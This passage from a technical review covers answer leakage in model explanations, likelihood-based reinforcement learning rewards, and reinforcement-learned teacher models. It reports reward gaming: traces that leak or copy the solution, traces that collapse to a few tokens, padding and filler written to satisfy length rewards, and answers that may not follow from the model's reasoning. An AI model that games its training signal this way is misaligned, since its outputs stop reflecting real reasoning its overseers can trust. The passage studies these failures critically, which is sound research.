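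LAS is undefined for two of the rows because the simulator classed every explanation as leaking. LAS also scores the vacuous rationales above the facts. REV gives the highest scores to the texts that state the answer and scores GPT-4's explanations below Flan-T5's, probably because a true-or-false answer is easy to infer from REV's baseline. On ECQA, REV ranks both versions of the human explanations well above the vacuous ones, as RORA does, so REV's results depend heavily on the type of question.

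RORA doesn't reduce leaks exactly to zero, and its scores depend on the reader. With DeBERTa, a larger reader, the facts scored 0.381 and the bare answer 0.024. The scores also depend on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, and all of them fell towards zero when it was above 100. The four models kept their order over a wide range of settings, but a researcher without known leaks to test on would find it harder to choose these settings.

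The correction lowers GPT-4's score from 0.501 to 0.283, so more than two-fifths of the original gain probably came from words that gave away the answer. The explanations aren't necessarily bad, since some may have reached the answer by sound reasoning and then stated it. RORA doesn't check facts or consistency, so a false explanation can still score well.

The human ratings are weaker evidence for the correction than they seem. RORA ranks the four models in the same order as the raters did, but so do the uncorrected gain and the accuracy gain. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Jiang and colleagues don't report this correlation for the uncorrected gain, so the correction may not have caused the better agreement. The raters also saw only explanations written by models, and none of the artificial leaks.

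Other raters might have preferred explanations that leaked the answer. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations without telling them to discount restatements of the answer. They found that leakage predicted the ratings better than any other variable they tested, and that LAS was not correlated with the ratings.

### Leakage in long reasoning traces

All these experiments used small readers, explanations of a few sentences, and questions with a handful of possible answers. They show that a bare answer can help a reader more than a real explanation does, and that correcting for this can reverse a ranking. Long traces carry the same risk, but the corrections are harder to use on them.

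In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) searched the traces of 12 reasoning models for where the correct answer first appears. The answer appeared in 84% of the correct traces for competition maths and 98% for graduate-level science and law-school logic. With so few traces that don't leak the answer, LAS would be noisy or undefined.

RORA has a different problem with maths. The researchers average over a dataset to find words that give away the answer. "True" stands out because it gives away the answer to many questions, but the number 12 doesn't, because it gives away the answer to one question and is an ordinary part of the working in others. Maths questions also have no short list of alternative answers from which to write false leaks.

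Stronger readers create another difficulty because they need the explanation less. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that large language models could often match the predictions of the model they were simulating even without an explanation or examples. On film reviews, their predictions matched the correct label almost every time, whatever else the prompt contained. An explanation can then do little to improve accuracy. One existing method replaces the names of the possible answers with anonymous labels, so that the simulator has to use the explanation.

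A simpler control suits long traces better, which is to score only the part before the answer first appears. If step $k$ is the last one before that point, the score is

$$\log p(a \mid q, t_{\le k}) - \log p(a \mid q).$$

In the pen example, the reader starts with a probability of 0.20 for the answer 12. When each trace is cut just before the sentence that first contains 12, the probability is 0.55 for trace A, 0.20 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.05 for D. The gains are 1.01, 0, 1.10 and −1.39 nats. Trace B no longer scores highest, and the answer no longer hides the mistake in D. But the cut also removes the correct division in D and the multiplication in A, because these are in the same sentences as the answer. In longer traces, it removes any checking the model does after proposing an answer.

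Roytburg and colleagues applied the same kind of cut to an accuracy-based measure. They gave two small models the beginnings of traces, let them continue the reasoning, and averaged their accuracy over beginnings of different lengths. They then repeated the calculation without the beginnings that already contained the answer. The rankings of the 12 writers with and without those beginnings had an average correlation of 0.84, but only 0.61 on the science questions. Excluding them moved Kimi-K2-Thinking from first to sixth on maths and from second to ninth on science.

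Copying may not explain all of that fall, because the excluded beginnings were also longer and contained more reasoning. The search for answers was also imperfect. On maths questions, it looked for set patterns, such as an answer in a box or after "therefore". In a hand-labelled sample, it missed about a quarter of the statements of the answer. On the other questions, a model judged each sentence, and about a third of the sentences it flagged did not commit to an answer.

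One difficulty is deciding what counts as a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a model to check that hints for maths problems don't reveal the answer. The model must flag the answer and any equivalent value or expression, but allow methods and partial set-ups. By that rule, "6 times 2" is a leak in the pen problem because it equals 12, even though it is also the last step of the working. Leaks are also hard to define in logic puzzles with many-part answers, because a trace can reveal one part at a time. Cheng and colleagues found that readers can use those parts before the whole answer appears.

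Where the answer appears in a trace may be more informative than whether it appears. Roytburg and colleagues found that the answer typically first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through a trace, and before the halfway point in only 10% to 16% of traces. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a trace "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 maths problems. When the prompt gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it, 47.4% of the traces were answer-first, compared with 26.6% when the prompt contained only the problem.

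Both sets contained only traces with the correct final answer, so the usual filter would accept them all, but training on the traces that leaked the answer early did much more harm. Students trained on the answer-first traces from the first set scored 29.8 percentage points lower on a maths test than students trained on traces for the same problems that the model had written without seeing the answer. For traces that stated the answer later, the gap was 8.6 points.

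An early mention doesn't prove that the model knew the answer in advance, since more than a quarter of the traces written without access to the answer were also answer-first. The model may have guessed correctly and then checked the guess, or the same number may have appeared for another reason.

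## What models write when rewarded for the answer's likelihood

Developers also use the likelihood of the correct answer as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write traces that make this answer more likely. Usually the same model writes the trace and computes the likelihood. After the model writes a trace, a program appends the reference answer (the correct answer supplied with the question), and one forward pass gives the probability of that answer.

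Rewarding the answer's likelihood is attractive mainly because it needs no checker. Even in maths, a checker has to recognise that 8/5 and 1.6 are the same number, and equivalent answers are harder to recognise outside maths. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the example of asking whether quantum physics is deterministic. If the reference answer is "No", a strict checker rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic." A second language model could judge such answers, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, point out that this second model takes up memory during training and that the model being trained may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

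The reward is also graded, so it can separate better traces from worse ones even if every trace in a group leads to a wrong answer.

These rewards leave out the baseline $\log p(a \mid q)$, which is the same for every trace on a question and would cancel when the program subtracts the group's average. Rewarding the log-probability therefore compares traces in the same way as rewarding the likelihood gain.

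### Five rewards

Zhou and colleagues' method, VeriFree, uses the plain probability:

$$R = p(a \mid q, t).$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time after a certain trace. An exact-match checker gives that trace 1 or 0, depending on which answer the model produces, whereas VeriFree always gives it 0.8. The average reward is the same if only one wording is correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the training updates noisier.

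*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens, so that one unexpected token can't ruin the score:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid q, t, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this reward agrees well with human judgement on general questions. Given one right and one wrong response, it ranks the right one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one.

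A third option is the log-probability, $R = \log p(a \mid q, t)$, which some developers divide by $n$.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced a variant called JEPO. A model's overall chance of giving the right answer is the average of $p(a \mid q, t)$ over the traces it might write. If two traces are equally likely and lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that chance is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. But the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never be the higher of the two, so the log-probability reward maximises only a lower bound. JEPO gets closer to the true value by scoring a group of $N$ traces together:

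$$R = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(a \mid q, t_j).$$

Each trace's credit depends on how much this score changes when the program leaves that trace out.

*NOVER* (2025) ranks the traces in a group by the answer's perplexity, $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(a \mid q,t)\big)$, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The ranking discards how much the perplexities differ.

### Training the reader too

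Because the writer is also the reader, each update changes both how it writes traces and how it answers after them. For VeriFree and the log-probability reward, the update follows the direction

$$R\,\nabla \log p(t \mid q) + w\,\nabla \log p(a \mid q, t).$$

The first term makes well-rewarded traces more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after the trace the model just wrote. Its weight $w$ is $p(a \mid q, t)$ for VeriFree and 1 for the log-probability reward.

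Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. VeriFree hardly trains the model to answer 6 after this trace, because 6 is unlikely there. The log-probability reward trains it to do so at full strength. They suspect that this teaches a model to give the right answer even when its reasoning leads to a different one, which would make its answers depend less on its traces. They did not test this directly.

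### Long answers

A more basic problem with plain probability is that it is effectively zero for long answers. Suppose a reference proof has 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −1.3 per token after one trace and −1.2 after another. The totals are −390 and −360 nats, so the second trace makes the proof about ten trillion times as likely. But the probabilities are roughly 10<sup>−169</sup> and 10<sup>−156</sup>, too small for either to be a useful reward. The log-probability rewards differ by 30. *RLPR* notes that VeriFree had been limited to answers shorter than seven tokens.

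The logarithm has the opposite weakness, because it has no lower limit. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log-probability drops by 4.6 nats, even though the model was very unlikely to write that token either way. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) found that a few such tokens often dominated the total, so it softened the penalty for them.

### A comparison on short and long answers

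Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards, except NOVER's, on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain maths problems with short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of theorems with proofs, have mostly long answers that a program can't check. For comparison, they also trained models with a right-or-wrong reward on the maths problems, and with ordinary supervised training on the reference answers without any trace.

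The table shows the results for Llama. "Top answer" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Trace lengths are in tokens and include about five formatting tokens.

| Training | MATH, top answer correct | MATH, sampled answer correct | MATH, perplexity | MATH, trace length | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, trace length |
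|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.3 | 303 | 3.06 | 9 |
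| JEPO | – | – | – | – | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards compared led to similar accuracy when the model gave its top answer. The comparison leaves out JEPO because the researchers ran it on MATH only with smaller groups, where it did about as well as the log-probability. On proofs, the model learned nothing from VeriFree, as expected from the arithmetic above. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only the log-probability reward performs well in every setting.

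That conclusion depends on what counts as performing well. When the models sampled their answers, the log-probability reward did worse than the right-or-wrong reward, by 7 percentage points in the table and by 13 for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Models trained on log-probabilities spread some probability over all plausible answers, which keeps them from being confidently wrong but also makes them sample wrong answers more often. The average token probability reward nearly matched the log-probability reward on long answers, and its main shortcoming was higher perplexity on maths.

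The researchers also judged the long-answer models only by the likelihood those models assigned to the reference answers. Nobody graded the models' own proofs.

### Traces that disappear

The log-probability reward changed the traces as well as the answers. On maths problems, traces became shorter early in training and then recovered. Qwen's ended up longer than before, at 533 tokens on DeepScaleR compared with 218. On the long-answer datasets, traces shrank to between 5 and 17 tokens and stayed that short. The models had practically stopped reasoning, and their perplexity matched that of models given supervised training without traces.

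Traces also collapsed when the reward was the average token probability, so the shortening is not specific to the logarithm. VeriFree cut Qwen's traces on Alpaca from 84 tokens to 17. Traces on proofs stayed long under VeriFree only because it had no effect there.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely reason for the initial drop in trace length. When the untrained Llama model wrote 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems, longer traces for the same problem tended to go with a lower log-probability of the reference answer. Reinforcement learning compares traces for the same problem, so it pushed the model towards shorter ones from the start. With plain probability on MATH, the correlation between trace length and reward was slightly positive, and the traces didn't shrink.

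It is less clear why traces recovered on maths but not on long answers. One hypothesis is that long traces take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of their tokens helped. But if so, artificially keeping the traces long should have worked, and it didn't. Another is that the model can reason internally while it writes a long answer but has no time to do so in a short one. The researchers did not test this.

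The scoring of long answers may also contribute. The model predicts each token of a reference proof with all the earlier tokens of that proof in its context. Unlike the earlier tokens of a short numerical answer, these already reveal the method and most of the intermediate results, so a trace can add little.

Jensen's inequality may be another cause. *RLP* (2025) notes that the lower bound is exact when the prediction ignores the trace. If two traces both lead to a probability of 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.69, compared with −1.20 for traces that lead to 0.9 and 0.1, although the overall chance of a right answer is the same. The log-probability reward therefore favours a model whose answers don't vary with its traces, but this is probably a minor factor. JEPO reduces the penalty for variation, and Llama's traces on proofs were 34 tokens long with it, compared with 9 with the log-probability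 reward, but it made almost no difference on Alpaca.

The researchers tried three remedies. The first two, a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for each token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, preserved longer traces but made the reference answers less likely. For the third, they first trained the model to predict reference answers after its own traces, so that it would be used to having a trace in its context. Traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity only matched that of supervised training.

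Reasoning may still help with long answers. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports that JEPO overtook supervised training on long answers after about ten times as much training as Kwiatkowski and colleagues used.

Still, the reward favours any trace that makes the reference answer likely, whether or not it contains reasoning. If an almost empty trace does that best early in training, the model learns to write almost nothing. A teacher that has the solution in its prompt can learn to repeat it, while a writer that can't see the answer has to find or guess it before its trace can leak it.

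### Changing the reward

Right-or-wrong rewards can also shorten traces. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a query to Netflix's recommendation system was sensitive. Its traces shrank from about 300 tokens to 170, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Dong and colleagues gave the model a bonus for length, it wrote nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and the score dropped to 0.210. A penalty for missing a target length produced coherent filler and a score of 0.760. The score rose to 0.851 only when they restricted the bonus to correct answers, which produced traces of about 980 tokens. The filler traces were just as long, so length is a poor sign that a model is reasoning.

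Traces can also be too long for a likelihood reward to work. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that as traces grew longer, the probability of the reference answer became more similar between traces that ended in right answers and traces that ended in wrong ones. Their mathematical explanation assumes that differences specific to each trace fade with length. That is most of what they were trying to explain, so their measurements are stronger evidence than the explanation.

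In response, Kao and colleagues added a length penalty to RLPR's reward. The penalty applies only when every trace in a group is among the longest fifth of the batch and the group's rewards are unusually close together. They also trained less often on questions where the model was unsure of its immediate answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 58.0%, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. They suggest that their method may favour easy questions and short traces too much.

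*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) encourages alternative phrasings of the answer by adding a bonus when the model's own answer is less likely than the reference answer, but only by a small margin. Its average over six reasoning benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than RLPR's, but nearly all of that gain came from a single competition with 30 problems.

Xiao and colleagues score the answer that the model actually gives. If $y$ is that answer and $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the traces in the group, the reward is

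$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j p(y \mid q, t_j)\, p(a \mid q, t_j)}{\sum_j p(y \mid q, t_j)}.$$

An answer scores well if the traces that make it likely also make the reference answer likely, as they usually do when it paraphrases the reference. But a wrong answer can earn credit. On one problem whose correct answer was 14, the model's answers of 14, 13 and 94 scored 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on general questions with this reward averaged 48.7% accuracy, compared with 47.7% with a model-based checker and 44.9% with VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no difference between VeriFree (46.9%) and a model-based checker (47.0%) on one benchmark with a smaller model. *Checking the Checkers* warns that results for the same method vary between papers that grade answers differently. Xiao and colleagues' reward also provides less information about the trace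 than the other rewards do, because two traces in a group that end in the same answer always receive the same reward.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, give each token of the trace its own credit. They start from the log-probability reward, which in their tests matched the accuracy of a right-or-wrong reward on maths and science (31.5% for both) and beat it on general questions (36.4% against 34.6%). They then give extra credit to tokens that become more likely when the prompt contains the reference answer. With limits on the size of these adjustments, accuracy rose to 34.0% on maths and science and 37.0% on general questions. Piao and Park warn that the extra credit may go to tokens that merely reveal the answer, since these also become more likely once the answer is in the prompt.

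## Scoring each step by how likely the student finds it

Cetin and colleagues train a teacher model with the solution in its prompt, so it could earn a likelihood reward by copying the solution into its trace. To discourage copying, they subtract a penalty for text to which a student model would assign low probability if it had only the question.

They call the result a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, or RLT, and give it the solution for two reasons. First, a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward learns nothing from problems it never solves, so mainly large, capable models improve. Second, that reward trains a model to solve problems, while a teacher's job is to write text that a student can learn from. An RLT only has to explain how to get from the question to the solution it was given.

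### Two scores for one explanation

The teacher's prompt contains a question $q$ and a solution $s$, a short write-up rather than just a final answer. The teacher writes an explanation $t$. A program then arranges the three texts in the order a student would produce them, with the question first, the explanation next between thinking tags, and the solution last. One forward pass of the student, with its weights fixed, measures how well it predicts the explanation from the question and the solution from the question and explanation together.

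The solution score is the student's average log-probability over the tokens of the solution, plus a small multiple of the lowest one:

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}_i\, \ell_i + \alpha \min_i \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \log p_S(s_i \mid q, t, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The KL penalty compares two predictions of each token in the explanation. The teacher, $p_T$, has the question and the solution in its context, while the student, $p_S$, has only the question. Both have the explanation so far, $t_{<j}$:

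$$r^{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}_j\, D_j + \alpha \max_j D_j, \qquad D_j = D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<j}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid q, t_{<j})\big).$$

The reward is the solution score minus the weighted penalty:

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}, \qquad \lambda = 3, \quad \alpha = 0.01.$$

Cetin and colleagues chose these weights so that the components would be about the same size on the teacher's initial outputs, and did little further tuning. For each question, the teacher writes a group of 64 explanations.

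The minimum and maximum keep a single bad token from having almost no effect on the score of a long explanation. In a 4,000-token explanation, the average gives each token a weight of 1/4,000. The maximum adds 0.01 to the worst token's weight, which is forty times what the average gives it.

The solution score measures whether the explanation is usable, but as Cetin and colleagues point out, it can't by itself distinguish an explanation that guides the student step by step from one that makes the solution likely without showing a path to it. The KL penalty is meant to separate the two. But the scoring student never trains on the explanation, so neither term measures learnability directly.

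### What the KL penalty covers

Suppose an explanation opens with "The price is". The teacher has the solution in its prompt and gives "12" a probability of 0.99, while the student gives it 0.05. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence at this position is

$$0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.91 \text{ nats}.$$

If both models had instead given "so" and "therefore" a probability of 0.5 each, the divergence would be zero, even though neither word was predictable. The penalty applies where the teacher gives a high probability to a token that the student gives a low one, often because the teacher took it from the solution. Differences in style also add to the penalty, since the two models have different weights.

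The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the student gives two opening steps a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01. With the teacher first, as in the reward, the divergence is 0.64 nats. With the student first, it would be 1.61 nats, because that version weights the teacher's unlikely opening by the student's probability of 0.5. The order used in the reward therefore penalizes a teacher less for concentrating on one of several routes that are plausible under the student's distribution.

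Adhinarta (2026), in *Good teachers don’t cheat*, gives a theoretical argument for such a penalty. He considers a teacher $g$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim g}\big[R(q,t)\big] - \beta\, D\big(g(\cdot \mid q, s) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid q)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward for a text and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible teacher is

$$g^*(t) \propto p_S(t \mid q)\, e^{R(q,t)/\beta}.$$

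The solution isn't a separate input on the right, so a perfect teacher would write the same texts without it. Having the solution only makes those texts easier to find during training. If the answer is 42, a teacher that writes only "42" gets the full reward but also a very large penalty.

This argument doesn't carry over exactly to RLT, because Adhinarta's penalty in effect adds up the divergences at every position, while RLT mostly averages them. If the giveaway "12" above opens a 400-token explanation, it adds 3 × (2.91/400 + 0.01 × 2.91), or about 0.11, to RLT's penalty. If another token already has a larger divergence, the maximum doesn't change and the "12" adds only 0.02. Adding up the divergences with the same weight would make its contribution 8.7. RLT's penalty is therefore much better at preventing a teacher from copying a whole solution than from giving one early hint in a long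 text.

### The pen traces under the combined reward

In the pen example, the solution is the single token "12", and we ignore the small terms with $\alpha$. The average divergences below are invented, like the probabilities.

| Trace | Content | Log-probability of 12 | Average KL divergence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straightforward working | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| B | The answer, stated twice | −0.03 | 1.50 | −4.53 |
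| C | Correct but unusual working | −0.11 | 0.90 | −2.81 |
| D | Working with a wrong price per pen | −0.22 | 0.15 | −0.67 |

Trace B had the highest likelihood gain but now comes last, because a student given only the question assigns a low probability to the price appearing before any working. But trace D almost ties with A, because it reads like an ordinary solution and we assume the student assigns its mistake a fairly high probability.

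If these four traces formed a group in training, the standard adjustment would give A +0.93 and D +0.92, so training would push the teacher toward both kinds almost equally. Trace C would get −0.40 even though every step in it is correct. The order of A and D also depends on the weight $\lambda$, and D would score higher than A at $\lambda = 3.5$.

Real divergences are probably smaller than these. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) measured how much a teacher's predictions on fixed texts change when its prompt includes the solution. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the student rose by 0.03 to 0.14.

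### Training a teacher without the penalty

Cetin and colleagues tested the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero, training a new teacher, and training a new student on its explanations. They also trained a teacher without the minimum and maximum terms. All students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the table gives their accuracy on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

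| Training data for the student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Explanations, no KL penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Explanations, no minimum or maximum | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |

Without the KL penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. One problem is to work out how many sheets of paper it takes to print N pages double-sided. The teacher with the full reward tries a few values of N, finds that it must divide by two and round up, and checks the formula on more examples. The teacher without the penalty copies the written solution word for word, including headings and code. Such an explanation makes the solution very likely, because language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context.

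A student trained on these copies learns to write a finished solution between its thinking tags and then write it again. On a new problem, it has no solution to copy and hasn't practised working one out. It solved 319 of the 500 MATH problems, down from 371 before training, while the student of the full-reward teacher solved 414. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the test results. Training on traces that score almost perfectly on likelihood can therefore leave a student worse off than no training.

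The experiment gives less support to the idea that the penalty works by enforcing step-by-step guidance. A copied solution reveals the answer, but it also reads like a polished write-up, while the student model used for scoring assigns higher likelihood to informal thinking that starts with something like "Okay, let's see". The penalty discourages both the leak and the change of style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Cetin and colleagues also don't report a teacher trained with the KL penalty alone. Part of the improvement might come simply from explanations that resemble the student's own reasoning.

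The minimum and maximum terms mattered less for accuracy. The student trained without them solved 19 fewer MATH problems and about five fewer science questions, which could be chance. The terms had a clearer effect on length. With the full reward, explanations were 39% longer on average than edited traces from DeepSeek's R1, and without the two terms they were almost twice as long. In the printing problem, the teacher without these terms repeatedly checks the same formula on the same small numbers. Each easy repetition lowers the average divergence, so padding dilutes the penalty for difficult steps.

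### How well the students do

The main experiment uses about 17,000 maths and coding problems. The teacher, also a Qwen2.5-7B model, trained on them for 125 steps and then wrote explanations for the same problems. Cetin and colleagues used these explanations unedited. The 7B students trained on one explanation per problem. For the 32B students, the researchers generated up to 16 per problem and picked one that fitted the training length limit. If none fitted, they used the solution score to choose. Their strongest baseline, Bespoke, trains the same students on traces for the same problems from R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, after another model has edited the traces. Two further baselines use edited traces from QwQ and Gemini Flash Thinking.

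| Student | Source of traces | Problems | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | R1 | 1,000 | 13.3% | 80.0% | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| 7B | RLT | 1,000 | 20.0% | 80.4% | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| 7B | R1 | 17,000 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B | RLT | 17,000 | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B | None | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
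| 32B | R1 | 1,000 | 46.7% | 92.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% |
| 32B | RLT | 1,000 | 60.0% | 94.0% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| 32B | QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| 32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B | RLT | 17,000 | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the students got one attempt at each. With 17,000 training problems, the RLT students beat the R1 students by one AIME problem at both 7B and 32B. Because the average weights the three tests equally, that one problem accounts for 1.1 points of their overall lead, which is 2.9 points at 7B and 1.8 points at 32B.

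*Residual Advantage* (2026) estimated the noise by running one unchanged Qwen3-8B model on AIME 2024 three times, with eight attempts per problem each time. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.25 points. With one attempt per problem, it would be about 3.5 points, so a gap of one problem is almost no evidence of a real difference. But the RLT students were ahead of the R1 students in all twelve matched comparisons. The comparisons share test problems and a teacher, so they aren't independent, but they make it likely that RLT's explanations are at least as good as R1's traces for these students.

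Sakana AI, where Cetin and colleagues work, reports 26.3% for the 7B student and 18.9% for the one trained on R1's traces. These figures match the relative improvements over the untrained student (10.3/39.2 and 7.4/39.2), not the accuracies. The company also says training the 32B student took less than a day on one machine, while traditional reinforcement learning would have taken months. But that compares distillation with reinforcement learning, and training on R1's existing traces would also have been quick.

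RLT's advantage was less consistent on further tests. The 7B RLT student scored lower than the R1 student on coding problems (34.6% against 36.1%) but higher on olympiad problems (46.1% against 43.3%). At 32B, the RLT student scored higher on the hardest coding problems (32.5% against 26.2%).

Cetin and colleagues then continued training the 7B students with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The average rose to 50.5% for the RLT student and 48.3% for the R1 student. The same reinforcement learning without prior distillation produced 40.8%. They also trained a 7B teacher to solve problems in the usual way and used its traces to prepare a student, which ended at 38.6% with unedited traces and 43.9% with traces edited by GPT-4.1 mini. For a small teacher, changing the task and reward seems to have made a large difference.

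### Transfer and ranking

In the countdown task, a model combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Cetin and colleagues had the RLT, without further training, explain solutions to 16,000 such problems, then trained a student on the explanations. The student solved more problems than a model trained directly on the task with reinforcement learning, which solved 50.8%. A student trained only on the original maths and coding data solved 49.2%, so direct reinforcement learning added little.

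However, the RLT needs a solution for each training problem, while direct reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. The comparison also doesn't include explanations from the teacher before reinforcement learning, so it shows that the trained teacher's explanations are useful on a new task, but not how much of that is due to the reward.

Another experiment tested the reward more directly. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for every problem, and the researchers ranked each problem's explanations by the reward. They put the top-ranked explanations in one dataset, the second-ranked ones in another, and so on, then trained a new 7B student on each dataset. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's performance was above 0.89.

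The problems and the teacher were the same in every dataset, so this is good evidence that the reward predicts learnability among a model's ordinary outputs. It doesn't show which part of the reward is responsible, or whether the prediction still holds after a teacher has been trained to maximise the reward, since the teacher might have learned to produce texts that exploit it.

The top-ranked dataset produced 90% of the improvement that R1's traces did. If that figure refers to the average over the three tests, the student scored about 45.9%, and training the teacher added another 3.6 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from sampling from the initial teacher and selecting the top-ranked traces.

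Cetin and colleagues had briefly trained that initial teacher on R1's edited traces to teach it the format. The student that computed the reward was the finished Bespoke model, which had trained on R1's traces for the same problems. The KL penalty therefore pulled the teacher towards text that a model trained on R1's traces would write. They say that another student, trained on only 1,000 examples, gave similar rewards. Still, the result is better described as a small teacher improving on R1's traces than as one replacing R1.

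They also report that RLT explanations add checks that R1's traces lack and refer less often to tools such as calculators. This is hard to judge from their examples, because the full R1 trace and the full RLT explanation they show for the printing problem are nearly identical, perhaps by mistake.

### Likely steps and learnable steps

There is a good argument for preferring traces the student finds likely. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct traces, which end in the right answer, from reachable ones, in which the student could plausibly have produced every step. During training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps, but on a new problem it has to continue from its own. If its style differs from the teacher's, small deviations add up, and it reaches situations it never saw in training.

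But a reachable step can be false. RLT's reward doesn't check the arithmetic, and a mistake that the student would also make hardly increases the KL penalty. Adhinarta's formula raises the same concern. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the penalty's weight is very small, the ideal teacher reproduces the student's own outputs except those with wrong answers. Most of these will be sound if the student can solve the problem, but if it almost never does, many may be lucky guesses or, like trace D, contain a mistake that a later step happens to undo.

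A step can also be unlikely because it contains what the student needs to learn. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a teacher's surprising tokens as probable clues to the solution. It takes each token's surprisal under the student (its negative log-probability), subtracts the surprisal the student would expect at that point, and scales the difference by the surprisal's usual variation. A high value marks a likely clue. It also notes that the student may still be able to produce a surprising token. RLT's reward would penalize the teacher for most surprising tokens, and only a large enough increase in the solution score would offset the penalty.

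*PAST* (2026) uses a toy problem to make the difference between likely and learnable precise. A response is a string of ten binary digits, and it is correct if all ten match. An untrained student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher with one hidden digit in its prompt always succeeds by writing that digit ten times.

*PAST* uses a version of this problem to prove that a perfect teacher can fail to teach a student. The student writes the strings, and the teacher only predicts each next digit. The hidden digit is the last one in the student's string, so the earlier digits don't reveal it. Averaged over many attempts, the teacher predicts 0 and 1 equally often at every position. The student already writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, so it learns nothing.

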